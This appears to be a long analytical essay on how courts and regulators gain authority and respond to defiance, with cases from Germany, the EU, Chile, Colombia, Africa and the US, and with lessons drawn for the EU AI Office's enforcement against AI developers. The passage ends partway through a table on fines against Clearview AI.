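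Avoidance can also become a habit. Delaney warns that people who are used to a court ducking divisive issues may not accept it when it finally decides one. She asks what the point of gaining public confidence would be if judges could never use it. The result can be worse in Schroeder's model, where judges who think defiance is likely enough uphold everything and governments pass whatever they like. The judges then learn nothing about which governments would have obeyed, so a court that has underestimated its own strength cannot find out.

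Restraint can also encourage opponents to resist. If the German and Strasbourg findings are right, governments that ignore warnings or complain loudly get gentler treatment than governments that quietly try to follow the law. AI companies could learn the same lesson. If the AI Office dropped a case against a developer that threatened to leave Europe but pursued a cooperative one over the same conduct, other developers would have good reason to make threats.

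### When judges can confront a ruler

Verdugo (2021), in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*, thinks scholars recommend caution too readily. He says judges should compare what a government would lose by obeying a ruling with what it would lose by disobeying. If it would lose more by disobeying, judges can rule against it even on something it cares about intensely. They can also increase that loss through how they write the ruling. Verdugo's main method is to create what he calls a constitutional paradox, in which a ruler can ignore the judges only by discrediting something the ruler relies on.

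His example is Chile under General Augusto Pinochet. Pinochet's 1980 constitution gave him eight years as president, after which voters would accept or reject the military's candidate for another term. It also created a constitutional court. In 1985 the regime drafted a law under which the tribunal overseeing elections would start work only after that vote. The constitutional court ruled that the tribunal had to oversee that vote too, and Pinochet's government complied. In October 1988 he lost by about 56% to 44%, and he handed over the presidency in 1990.

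Pinochet could have ignored the judges, but his claim to office came from the constitution they were applying. The commanders of the other armed services shared power with him and had their own reasons to want the constitution followed. On the night of the vote, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet had lost, before the government had admitted it.

The same reasoning helps explain why Russia's judges failed in 1993. Yeltsin was trying to get rid of the Soviet-era constitution they were defending, so he lost little by discrediting it.

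Verdugo accepts that a paradox is not always available and notes that the Chilean court also served the regime. He could work backwards from a case that turned out well, but judges have to estimate in advance what the ruler stands to lose. A judge in 1985 could not have been sure that Pinochet would obey. Still, Verdugo's two questions are better guidance than a general preference for caution, because they concern the particular case rather than how weak the court feels.

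An AI regulator could use the same idea by holding a developer to its own promises. Several leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and published policies on how they will test dangerous models. A company would find it awkward to defy an order to follow its own policy, since customers and governments rely on those policies when deciding whether to trust it. However, companies might respond by promising less.

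### Telling patience from weakness

Restraint alone is little evidence that a court was building power, because weak courts often decline to use their powers anyway, as Dixon observes. To show that restraint built power, a researcher would need to find a later ruling against an opponent about as strong as the one the judges had avoided, on an equally important issue, and evidence that the opponent obeyed. The researcher would also have to rule out that the court would have won if it had confronted the first opponent. Private papers or interviews could help show whether the judges had been waiting for anything.

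Colombia's rulings on presidential re-election come close. The Constitutional Court had replaced the Supreme Court as guardian of the constitution in 1991. In 2005 it let the very popular President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term, while stressing that the amendment allowed only one re-election. In 2010 it blocked his attempt to seek a third term, and he accepted the decision. Issacharoff, García-Jaramillo and Benítez-Rojas (2020), in *Judicial Review of Presidential Re-Election Amendments in Colombia*, trace both rulings to the court's doctrine that an amendment may change the constitution but not replace it.

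The court faced Uribe both times, and the stakes for him were at least as high in 2010, so this case is better evidence than one in which a court waits for its opponent to leave office. But the 2010 ruling came three months before the presidential election, when rivals in Uribe's own camp were ready to run. The law that would have allowed him a third term also had serious procedural flaws. Nobody can say whether the court would have had more or less power in 2010 if it had ruled against him in 2005.

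None of these studies settles whether holding back helps a court gain power or compliance. Tommasini examines three courts that all ended up with the power they wanted, so he cannot show how many patient courts failed to get it. Stiansen and Voeten have the strongest research design, but they measure how far the Strasbourg judges held back, not whether doing so improved compliance afterwards. Schroeder's data have the same limit. A proper test would compare courts that held back with courts under similar pressure that did not, and follow both for years. It would have to include the courts that governments destroyed.

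A regulator can make its restraint easier to judge. If the AI Office postponed a case, it could publish the date of its next review and what the company had to do by then. Outsiders could then check whether it acted on that date.

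## Gaining allies who make defiance costly

A court can avoid some defiance by holding back. It can also deter defiance by finding allies who will punish governments that disobey. These allies may be voters, other judges, other governments, or the lawyers and companies that use the court regularly. They differ in how much they can hurt a government and in what they want in return.

### Voters who notice

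In August 1995, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every classroom of its public elementary schools. Church leaders and Chancellor Helmut Kohl attacked the ruling, and more than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich. The judges tried to calm the reaction by announcing that they had worded part of the ruling badly. In December, Bavaria's parliament passed a new law that still put a cross in every classroom. Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* quotes one of the court's judges joking that Bavarian classrooms had more crucifixes after the ruling than before it. Under the new law, if a parent objected, the principal had to look for a compromise that followed the majority's wishes as far as possible.

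Another German evasion attracted much less attention. In 1992 the judges struck down a fixed public payment to every party that won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election. They wanted a party's public money to depend on its support among citizens. Two years later parliament granted parties DM 1 for each vote, plus an extra DM 0.30 for each of the first 5 million. The extra came to DM 1.5 million for any party with at least 5 million votes, so for large parties it worked much like the old fixed payment.

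In *Transparency and Judicial Deference* (2004), Vanberg argues that politicians are afraid to evade a ruling when the public supports the court and enough voters are likely to notice the evasion. He calls the second condition transparency. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 10 by keeping a policy that judges have struck down but loses 30 if voters notice. If there is a 50% chance that they notice, the government's expected loss is 15, so it obeys. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 6, so it evades. The party-finance law was too technical for most voters to follow. Everyone in Bavaria knew about the crucifixes, but so many voters agreed with their government that it had little to fear.

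Vanberg (2004) tested the theory with statistics on the court's decisions, case studies, and interviews with judges and legislators. In the statistics, he classed subjects such as taxes, social insurance and party finance as hard for voters to follow, and family law, asylum and individual rights as easy. He found that the judges held back more on the hard subjects, where he assumed voters were unlikely to notice evasion.

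German judges can attract attention by holding a public hearing, which is optional in most kinds of case. *The Politics of Judicial Procedures* (Krehbiel, 2016) models hearings as a way for judges to deter governments from ignoring a ruling. Its data cover 613 reviews of laws between 1983 and 2013, 18% of which included a hearing. Krehbiel treated a government brief defending the law as a sign that the government might resist.

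| Outcome | Condition | Probability if true | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges hold a hearing | Government defends its law | 17% | 6% |
| Judges hold a hearing | Subject is easy to follow | 25% | 12% |
| Judges hold a hearing | Case is a constitutional complaint, the kind citizens can bring | 24% | 11% |
| Judges strike down the law | They held a hearing | 58% | 35% |

The last three rows cover only cases in which the government defended its law. Krehbiel found no statistically significant differences in the other cases and concluded that judges use hearings to deal with possible resistance. But the evidence for this conclusion is weak, because there were only 127 other cases, few of which had hearings, and the raw differences in them were at least as large.

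The evidence that hearings attract attention is better. In 231 cases from 2000 to 2013, the press published about 90% more articles about a ruling if the judges had held a hearing. The cases with hearings had received no more coverage than others before the judges announced the hearings. Krehbiel did not measure whether governments then obeyed more often. His data also cast some doubt on Vanberg's finding, because judges were about equally likely to strike down laws on easy and difficult subjects after he controlled for hearings and other factors.

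Mexico's Supreme Court publicised its decisions directly. In the summer of 2000 it ruled against President Ernesto Zedillo in a dispute with the lower house of Congress over records from the government's rescue of failing banks. The court promoted the decision in public, as Staton (2010) describes in *Decisions, Case Promotion, and Compliance*, and Zedillo handed over the records. He was a weak opponent because his party had just lost the presidency to Vicente Fox. About six weeks after the election, the judges had breakfast with Fox's transition team to discuss judicial reform, according to Staton's *Public Relations on the Mexican Supreme Court* (2010). They probably had more reason to impress Fox than to fear Zedillo.

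Publicity can also hurt a court, because it lets everyone see when a government ignores the court. As Staton and Moore explain, judges should seek attention when political conditions already let them act independently, and may prefer obscurity when conditions don't. The German court can take the risk of publicity. In a 2011 TNS Emnid survey, 80% of Germans said they trusted it, compared with 16% for political parties. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) argue that its judges can help the public notice evasion by writing press releases that are easy to read.

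Public support helps least when a ruling requires immediate action on an issue that dominates the news. Schroeder (2018), in *The political dynamics of constitutional review*, notes that courts usually rule years after a law passes, when the government that wanted it may be gone. In his model, judges lose 1 point by upholding a law they consider unconstitutional. Suppose they lose 0.3 points to political attacks if they strike it down, plus another point if the government is still in office and evades the ruling. They should then strike it down if the chance that the government is still in office is below 70%. When a ruling needs an immediate response, that chance is close to 100%, so even popular judges tend to give way.

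An AI regulator often has to act while an incident is still in the news, and few voters can tell whether a company has improved its tests. The AI Office could publish its orders, without confidential details, in terms a journalist could check.

### National judges as enforcers

The European Court of Justice had little public support, but it gained the help of judges in the member states. The 1957 Treaty of Rome let a national judge who was unsure what Community law meant refer the question to the European judges. The governments that signed the treaty expected little from this procedure. Alter's *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* drew on interviews with negotiators and on the ratification debates, and found that governments expected people to use references to question Community measures, while only the Commission or another government would challenge national laws.

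The European judges changed this in two rulings. In Van Gend en Loos (1963), a dispute over a Dutch import duty, they held that the treaty gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect. A year later, in Costa v. ENEL, they put Community law above national law. An importer could now go to a local court, argue that a national law broke the treaty, and ask the judge to refer the question to the European court. The European judges would reply that they could not review national laws, but would then describe the kind of national law the treaty did not allow. One of them, Federico Mancini, wrote that such replies led the national judge "hand in hand as far as the door".

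References from national courts made it much harder for governments to disobey. Alter writes that in the early years, governments called rulings illegitimate or told officials to ignore them. After the European judges ruled for a German importer, Alfons Lütticke, in a 1966 tax case, Germany's finance ministry told its tax offices not to apply the ruling. But importers took their claims to German tax courts, which did not accept that the ministry's instruction settled the matter. Once national judges applied European rulings, a government could ignore them only by ignoring its own courts, so it had to answer with legal arguments, where the European judges had the advantage.

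National judges had their own reasons to help. In most of the original member states, ordinary courts could not set aside national laws. Referring a case to the European Court of Justice gave a local judge that power, along with support against higher courts that might overturn the decision. *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration* credits this "judicial empowerment thesis" to Burley and Mattli, Alter, and the legal scholar Joseph Weiler. Burley and Mattli's *Europe Before the Court* (1993) explains legal integration mainly through the self-interest of judges, lawyers and litigants. Alter emphasizes competition between courts, since lower judges could use references to get around higher ones.

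National judges never fully submitted to the European Court of Justice. *European integration and national courts* notes that they routinely set aside national laws that conflict with European law but have not fully accepted the doctrines behind this. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court declared that a European ruling on the central bank's bond purchases did not bind Germany. Governments can also win national judges back. Conant, in *Court of Justice of the European Union and Crisis in the EU*, suggests that Hungary's courts protect Viktor Orbán's government from European review by not referring cases. Her evidence is indirect. Between 2010 and 2016, more people took human rights complaints against Hungary to Strasbourg, where they did not need a national judge to refer their case.

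The AI Office cannot copy this arrangement exactly, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But national judges could still make ignoring the office expensive. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and make it easier for an injured person to win if the product violated mandatory safety requirements. If judges decide that the AI Act's duties count as such requirements, a developer that ignored the office could face claims in 27 countries.

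### Whether the governments were in control

Some political scientists think the European judges mostly gave governments what they would accept. Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz, in *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration*, model this as a game. The judges rule for or against a government. A government that loses either obeys or refuses, and the other governments then either help it change the law or leave it isolated. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

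| Outcome | For the court | For the government |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rule for the government | 2 | 4 |
| Judges rule against it and it obeys | 4 | 2 |
| It refuses and the others leave it isolated | 3 | 1 |
| It refuses and the others change the law | 1 | 3 |

A government that expects support from other governments will defy a ruling against it, so the judges do better to rule in its favour. They can rule against it if it expects no support, because it will then obey. Governments outside the case therefore decide the result, even if they stay silent. Garrett and colleagues think the judges prefer isolated defiance to ruling for the government, because isolated defiance shows that other governments tacitly approve of the ruling. The tolerance-interval model, by contrast, treats every defied ruling as damaging.

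Garrett and colleagues examined disputes over bans on farm imports, equal pensions for men and women, and compensation for breaches of EU law. They found support for their model but do not call it conclusive. In May 1990, for example, the judges ruled that the equal-pay rule applied to occupational pensions. Governments feared enormous bills for past years, so they added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling's effect to work done after the ruling. In 1993 the judges adopted the same limit.

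Alter agrees that the governments could have attacked the court together. She thinks disagreement among them prevented it, while Garrett and colleagues treat that disagreement as a sign that some governments approved. Alter's explanation is stronger for the 1960s and 1970s, since governments had not asked for the powers the judges claimed and some told officials to ignore their rulings. The pension dispute fits Garrett and colleagues' explanation better, because the governments agreed on what they wanted and the judges gave way.

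### Governments that take sides in court

Governments can send the European judges written arguments in other countries' cases, which gives researchers a way to measure pressure on the judges. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla (2008) compared rulings from 1987 to 1997 with the positions governments had taken, giving more weight to governments with more votes on EU legislation. They concluded that the judges deferred more when governments were more likely to override their rulings. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell (2012) reanalysed the same data and rejected this conclusion, arguing that the threat of override was not credible. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin (2016) used newer data and found that the risk of override affected rulings.

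Governments may write in support of another government mainly when it has a good legal case. Suppose the law favours the defendant in 60 of 100 cases, and other governments support the defendant in 50 of those 60 and in 10 of the remaining 40. Judges who ignored politics would rule for the defendant in 83% of the cases with supporting arguments and 25% of the rest, which would look like strong political influence. To separate political influence from the legal merits, researchers need an independent measure of the merits, such as the opinion that the court's adviser, the advocate general, gives in many cases.

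The dispute matters to the AI Office because member governments have a right to join EU court cases. If OpenAI challenged a fine, several large governments could join on the Commission's side. They would give the judges better arguments for the fine, which would help even if the judges ignored politics, and OpenAI would learn that lobbying those governments to change the AI Act was unlikely to work.

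### Lawyers, litigants and insurers

People who use a court regularly can alert it to violations, and according to Alter's *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?*, the EU relies on private litigants to do this. Winning in court is often only a start, and Alter's *The European Union's Legal System and Domestic Policy* describes groups that combined rulings with political pressure to make their governments change national policy. The political scientist Charles Epp similarly argues that courts change little in society without organised lawyers and activists ready to use their rulings.

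Companies can be the strongest enforcers, as happened with oil tankers. Tanker crews used to dump the oil left in their tanks into the sea. The first international rule required them to use a cleaner procedure, but hardly anyone could check what they did far from land. A later rule required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and equipment for washing with crude oil. Owners obeyed it even though it was far more expensive, because anyone could see whether a ship had the equipment. Important ports turned away ships without it, insurers would not cover them, and oil companies would not charter uninsured ships.

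Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could do the same to an AI developer. They would need evidence as easy to check as a ballast tank, such as a certificate that an outside evaluator had tested the barriers around the developer's agents. Developers that had already paid for such barriers would have a reason to want the rule enforced against their rivals.

### Which allies came first

The European judges had a few allies before they claimed their main powers. Lawyers interested in European law had formed national associations, which joined in a federation in 1961, two years before Van Gend en Loos. Most national high courts became allies much later. France's highest ordinary court accepted that European law prevailed over later national laws in 1975, Italy's constitutional court in 1984 and France's highest administrative court in 1989.

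In September 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that France's restrictions on British lamb were illegal, but France kept them for months. The Commission had brought the case directly, so no French judge had ordered the government to lift them.

In December 1952, a little over a year after it opened, Germany's constitutional court obstructed Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plans for a joint European army, and his justice minister, Thomas Dehler, attacked the judges in public. The opposition, which disliked the army plan, had good reason to defend the court, and Dehler lost his post after the 1953 election. The surveys that show very high public trust in the court come from later decades. In Pakistan, too, the crowds that helped restore Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry came out only after Pervez Musharraf had suspended him.

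In these cases, the first allies were people who gained something specific from the court, such as lawyers who could win cases or an opposition that wanted to stop a policy. Wider support came later, sometimes only because the court was attacked. A few surviving courts cannot show that this order is necessary, but they do suggest that the AI Office should start with the firms that build on large models and need accurate information about them, since most voters have never heard of the office. OpenAI's directors had no such allies in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days.

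### What allies want in return

Russia's Constitutional Court got help from Vladimir Putin in 2001. Regional governments had been ignoring its rulings, and he pushed a law through parliament that set strict deadlines for compliance. Vanberg notes that the law's penalties applied only to regional governments, not to federal institutions. The judges could now enforce their rulings against Putin's opponents in the regions but not against Putin himself.

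An ally's enemies may also become the court's enemies. In 1993 Valery Zorkin's support for Russia's parliament ended whatever tolerance Yeltsin still had for the first Constitutional Court. Informal contacts can cause trouble too. *Talks, Dinners, and Envelopes at Nightfall* (Steininger, 2023) describes how Germany's constitutional court used them for decades, including regular meetings with the government, to build and protect its authority. In June 2021 its judges dined with Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet while they were considering a complaint against her by the right-wing populist party AfD. The party tried and failed to have them removed from the case. They ruled in its favour in 2022, but by then it could cite the dinner to suggest that the judges were too close to the government.

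A court's regular users also shape its work, because they bring the cases that matter to them and often have more money for lawyers than the people a rule was meant to protect. Complaints could cause the same problem for the AI Office. European developers would like their American competitors investigated, and some of their complaints will be correct. But if most of the office's early cases began with these complaints, the American government would call them protectionism, and EU governments worried about tariffs might stop defending the office. It would be safer to rely on complaints from customers and victims, and to investigate a European developer early if one had committed a similar breach.

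## What happens when a decision is defied

Allies can discourage defiance, but some governments and companies refuse to obey anyway. After Tatarstan ignored Russia's constitutional court in 1992, Yeltsin suspended the court within two years. Other bodies have faced open refusal early on and kept working. Whether a body survives defiance depends partly on how other governments react and partly on whether it can keep deciding cases in the meantime.

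### Three African courts that angered governments early

*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) draws on more than 50 interviews to compare three unusually similar regional courts. Each court belonged to a group of neighbouring states that cooperate on trade. All three began work in the 2000s, let individuals sue governments directly and enraged a government with one of their first rulings. In each region, the member governments could change the court's powers only by consensus.

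The quickest attack came in East Africa. Kenya was supposed to elect its members of the regional legislature, but its government had divided the seats among the parties in the national parliament. On 27 November 2006 the East African Court of Justice barred officials from recognising Kenya's members until it had decided the case, which delayed the legislature's session by more than six months. Kenya first tried to abolish the court, but Uganda and Tanzania, then the only other member states, would not agree. Government lawyers then told the two Kenyan judges to withdraw from the case or face public accusations of corruption. The judges refused, and the government had to apologise to one of them because it had recently praised his service.

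Kenya then got the treaty changed. Within 17 days of the ruling, the three presidents had approved an appeals chamber, new grounds for removing judges and a two-month deadline for private complaints. The East African Law Society sued over the lack of consultation. In 2008 the judges agreed with the society but left the amendments in force. Kenya still lost the original dispute because Uganda and Tanzania would not help it escape the ruling, and it held proper elections in May 2007. The court has since heard many human rights cases, although its appeals judges have used the deadline to throw out several.

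The Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) did not survive in any useful form after Zimbabwe defied it. In 2007 Michael Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, asked the Tribunal to stop the government from seizing his farm. The judges issued an interim order protecting him, but supporters of President Robert Mugabe kidnapped and beat him and burned the farm. In November 2008 the Tribunal ruled in Campbell v. Zimbabwe that the government had denied the farmers access to justice, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them. Alter and colleagues think the first finding alone would have given the farmers a mostly symbolic victory. The other two threatened Mugabe's whole land programme, and he told supporters that "no one will follow that".

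The judges twice found Zimbabwe in contempt and referred the matter to SADC's heads of government. Those leaders had not punished Mugabe even for breaking a power-sharing deal they had brokered. Zimbabwe's justice minister argued that the Tribunal had never legally existed, because too few states had ratified its founding protocol. An outside expert rejected this argument, and the region's justice ministers kept proposing compromises. But Mugabe could block the reappointment of judges, and the terms of five were due to expire in August 2010. Their departure left four judges, too few to accept new cases.

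Lawyers, campaigners and the judges themselves tried to save the Tribunal. SADC's secretariat kept them out of meetings and withheld the expert's report, and several people told the researchers that officials had helped Zimbabwe misstate the leaders' decisions in public. In August 2014 the leaders adopted a new protocol that ended private complaints. Campbell's lawyers had more success in South Africa, where a court ruling forced Zimbabwe to pay about $20,000 to keep property it owned there.

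The Gambia's attempt to limit the powers of the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) failed completely. In June 2008 the court found the Gambia responsible for abusing Ebrima Manneh, a journalist whom the government had detained. It ordered the government to free him and pay him $100,000, and President Yahya Jammeh ignored the order. When the court let a second journalist's torture case go ahead, the Gambia proposed new limits on it. One would have restricted human rights cases to treaties that the accused government had ratified, and the Gambia had not ratified the UN convention against torture.

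ECOWAS officials followed the rules on consultation and told lawyers and human rights groups about the proposals. Eleven groups issued a joint statement, and two sued to stop the changes. In autumn 2009 a committee of legal experts rejected the proposals, and the region's justice ministers agreed. Jammeh never paid either journalist. He lost power in January 2017, and later that year the new government agreed to pay compensation.

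### Why only one court was shut down

Alter and colleagues credit the officials and campaigners. In West Africa the secretariat gave the court's supporters time and information. Kenya rushed its amendments through before anyone could organise, and the East African secretariat apparently did not object. The SADC secretariat mostly shut campaigners out. The campaign groups also differed in strength. The East African Law Society receives compulsory dues from lawyers, while its Southern African counterpart relied on volunteers and late payments from national associations. East Africa's court also had an ally in the regional legislature, which had lobbied for the court and brought its first case.

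The researchers reject simpler explanations. The Gambia is small and had few allies, but its proposals were modest enough that other governments could easily have accepted them, and several were facing cases of their own. Land seizures were a far more contentious subject than torture or an election, and one argument made in the region was "if it happens to us, it happens to you next". Yet the justice ministers repeatedly endorsed reforms that would have kept private complaints.

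These replies are reasonable, but three cases are too few to separate so many possible causes. The struggle itself may also have partly shaped how the secretariats behaved. SADC's staff became less open as Mugabe grew more likely to win. Delay did not help the Tribunal, although Alter and colleagues think it helps a court's defenders. The Tribunal's opponents took about 45 months to win, compared with less than one month in East Africa.

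The rule on expired terms probably deserves more weight than it gets. Judges on West Africa's regional court stay in office until a successor arrives, so the court kept hearing cases when governments later delayed appointments for years. SADC had no such rule, so Mugabe could stop the Tribunal by letting the judges' terms expire. A regulator whose budget or leadership needs fresh approval every few years can have the same weakness.

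### When national judges refuse

Zimbabwe's High Court also refused to enforce the Campbell judgment. *Domestic Judicial Defiance and the Authority of International Legal Regimes* (Dyevre, 2016) models such refusals as a game between an international court and a national high court that want authority over the same subject. Each court can insist on its claim or give way. If only one insists, it gains the full value of that authority and the other loses the same amount. If both insist, they share the authority, but the resulting crisis damages the international court's standing and puts the national judges at risk of punishment from politicians who want their country to keep its commitments.

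When a decision is defied, the outcome depends on which side fears a crisis more. If a court values its authority at V and a crisis would do it harm C, then a crisis is worth (V − C)/2 to the court and giving way alone is worth −V. The court therefore prefers a crisis when C is less than 3V. If V is 2, for example, giving way is worth −2. The court would fight if C were 4, because a crisis would be worth −1, but would give way if C were 10, because a crisis would be worth −4.

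| | International court prefers to give way | International court prefers a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **National court prefers a crisis** | National court wins, and international law has little effect | Open conflict, with each ignoring the other |
| **National court prefers to give way** | Each tries to make the other back down first | International court wins |

Dyevre thinks the SADC Tribunal was a weak court that misjudged its opponents. A weak court that judges its opponents correctly rarely faces defiance, so open refusals to comply should be most common where an international court has some power but not enough to deter them. An AI regulator that starts to face open refusals might therefore be growing stronger.

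One refusal does not necessarily harm a court that has support elsewhere. Venezuela's Supreme Court refused to carry out an order from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2008, and the rest of the system continued. But each refusal makes the system less valuable to its other members, and Dyevre suggests enough refusals could make it collapse. He mentions this domino effect without modelling it.

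He also considers courts that deal with each other repeatedly and can threaten each other. A powerful national court can use threats to show which subjects it cares about most, and the international court can give way on those and win on others. If the national court is caught bluffing, its threats stop working. Germany's constitutional court could use threats this way because a refusal from Germany would damage the whole EU. The Czech constitutional court borrowed the German doctrine, openly defied the European Court of Justice in 2012, and ended up isolated.

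When Dyevre wrote, Germany's constitutional court had never carried out its threat to defy European rulings, but it did so in 2020, in its ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government had formally accepted that EU law comes first. By then the constitutional courts of Romania and Poland had also challenged European rulings. Nagy's *The Rebellion of Constitutional Courts* describes such challenges as an emerging rebellion against the idea that EU law prevails without exception. The German ruling gave other courts a respectable precedent, but it is weak evidence that one court's defiance leads others to follow, because Poland's government had taken control of the country's constitutional court years earlier and was already fighting the EU over judges.

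The European judges responded by tightening the law. According to Zglinski (2023), in *The new judicial federalism*, they held for the first time that a state can be liable when its highest courts fail in their duty to refer questions to them. In December 2025 they ruled that Poland had violated EU law through its constitutional court's decisions. Such rulings matter only if someone in the country wants to act on them, and by 2025 Poland's government did.

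### Worcester v. Georgia

In the best-known American case of defiance, the Supreme Court fared better than the people it had ruled for. Georgia required white people living on Cherokee land to hold a state licence, and in 1831 it sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living there without one. On 3 March 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and reversed his conviction, but Georgia kept him in prison.

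Many books quote President Andrew Jackson as replying, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it," but the earliest known printing of those words is by the journalist Horace Greeley in 1864. Jackson did write to a friend that the decision had fallen "still born" and could not coerce Georgia. But the Court had not ordered him to enforce it, because its term ended before it could act on Georgia's refusal to comply.

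In November 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Jackson now had to defend federal law and keep Georgia from joining South Carolina, so his allies pressed Georgia's governor to free the missionaries. Worcester and a fellow prisoner dropped their case and left prison in January 1833. Two months later Congress passed the Force Act, which also widened the powers of the federal courts. The Court's authority recovered because Jackson needed to defend federal authority for his own reasons. The Cherokee got no such help, and thousands died when the federal army expelled them in 1838.

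### Whether the public punishes defiance

Voters did not punish Jackson, and they re-elected him in 1832. Vanberg's theory predicts that voters who notice a leader ignoring a popular court will punish that leader. Researchers can test this by showing randomly assigned groups different stories about a leader and comparing the groups' answers.

*The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson, 2025) reports survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. Respondents read about pandemic policies such as lockdowns and vaccine approval, in versions that varied how the court and the executive behaved. Where people thought the courts were independent, a ruling helped turn them against an executive who had overstepped the constitution. Rulings by weak courts had no such effect. This suggests that a body needs a reputation before voters will defend its rulings,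 which is a problem for a new regulator. But the comparison covers only four countries, and Hungary and Poland differ from the other two in many ways besides their courts.

Voters are less likely to punish politicians from their own party for trying to weaken a court, at least in some studies. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson told Americans about politicians who wanted to weaken a court, and also had them choose between politicians with randomly varied features. Respondents punished politicians who wanted to weaken the court somewhat, mostly if they thought highly of the court, and less if the politician belonged to their own party.

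*Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, 2024) found that defiance can even win votes. The study divided Americans into three groups. One read nothing relevant. Another read that Democratic leaders objected to recent Supreme Court decisions, including the one that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and planned to ignore them. A third read a similar message from Republicans about decisions that their party disliked. Both messages described the decisions as violations of rights or as the work of a politicised court. People who read that their own party's leaders planned to defy the Court became more supportive of non-compliance and more willing to vote for a candidate who ignored a decision that had hurt their party.

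The studies point in different directions partly because they tested different things. In a March 2025 interview, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, Grossmann summarised the four-country research as finding that partisanship did not seem to interfere. Montgomery and colleagues gave respondents one side's argument, in language that justified defiance, which is closer to what loyal supporters hear from a leader who has decided to disobey. Both teams measured survey answers, which are easier to change than votes. Krehbiel's 2021 comparison of elections in more than 70 countries found that voters punished governments for ignoring courts, but mainly where respect for judges was already the norm.

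Polls show the same gap between principle and practice. In September 2025, 84% of Americans told Marquette Law School (2025) that a president must obey the Supreme Court. *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts* (O'Donohue, 2025) cites 82% for federal courts generally. But when asked about immigration, 40% of adults and 76% of Republicans agreed that Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop. *Divergence in support for ignoring out-party court decisions* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that the parties moved apart early that year, as Republicans became more willing to ignore decisions by judges from the other party.

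The gap was even larger in El Salvador. In 2018, 83% of Salvadorans said a president could not justify dissolving the highest court even in very difficult times. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele dismissed all the judges of its constitutional chamber, and over 70% supported him. O'Donohue calls the usual method "court-baiting", in which a leader adopts a popular but probably illegal policy and then blames judges for blocking it. He thinks organised protest protects courts better than favourable opinion because it requires effort and shows that people care. His main example is Israel in 2023, where strikes, protests and military reservists' threats not to serve helped push the defence minister to call for a pause in the government's plan.

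There is less evidence on whether defiance reduces trust in the court itself. In *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders*, Carlin, Castrellón and colleagues tracked how often Colombian officials disobeyed court orders protecting constitutional rights, and used the real rate in three survey experiments. They tested whether publicising defiance makes people accept it, but respondents found the rate unacceptably high. In the American experiment, by contrast, messages from party leaders could reduce approval of the Court as well as increase support for defying it. A regulator that publishes cases of defiance should therefore do so before the defiant company has explained itself to a sympathetic audience.

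A court can also lose respect by avoiding defiance. In the September 2025 poll, 55% of Americans thought the Supreme Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings that Trump might refuse to obey. Marquette Law School (2026) found that approval of the Court fell from 54% in March 2025 to 42% in April 2026, then recovered to 46% in May. Many things could explain the fall, including decisions that Democrats disliked, so these figures do not prove that caution caused it.

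### How often the American executive disobeyed

The Trump administration has lost enough cases since January 2025 that it is possible to start counting how often it obeyed court rulings. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration and found accusations of defiance or obstruction in 57, about 35%. That is a high share, but these are accusations, and some came from the people suing.

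Immigration cases produced firmer figures in early 2026. On 28 January Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases, nearly all of them that month. In New Jersey the Justice Department admitted in February to more than 50 violations in about 550 recent cases. The New Jersey figure is more useful because it includes a total and comes from the government's own lawyers. It suggests that officials broke roughly one order in ten, many by missing deadlines or moving detainees whom a judge had told them to keep in the state. The department called the violations unintentional, but that did not help people flown to Texas against a judge's order.

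Neither state is typical, since both had a flood of urgent immigration cases. States United's *Sharing the Facts About Americans’ Views About Government Respecting Court Rulings* lists examples from other subjects. In one, a federal judge rebuked officials in August 2026 for continuing to work on new mail-voting restrictions after an order to stop. The list comes from an advocacy group and leaves out orders that officials obeyed, so it cannot show how often officials defy orders.

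The administration behaved differently when the Supreme Court publicly ruled against it on a central policy. In February 2026 the justices struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law. The government stopped collecting them and immediately imposed new tariffs under a different statute. The figures and this episode together suggest that low-level disobedience was the larger problem. Thousands of officials carry out court orders, and few voters hear of a missed deadline.

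Schiltz also showed that a single judge can press an agency to comply by tying an unfulfilled order to a named official. He ordered the acting head of ICE, Todd Lyons, to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt over a detainee who had not received a hearing. The agency released the man, and the judge cancelled Lyons's appearance.

### Companies beyond a regulator's reach

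A company with no office, staff or money in a country can ignore that country's regulators more easily than a government agency can ignore its own courts. The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, and it sells searches to police forces. European data-protection authorities found that it had no legal basis for collecting images of Europeans' faces.

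| Country | Date of fine | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
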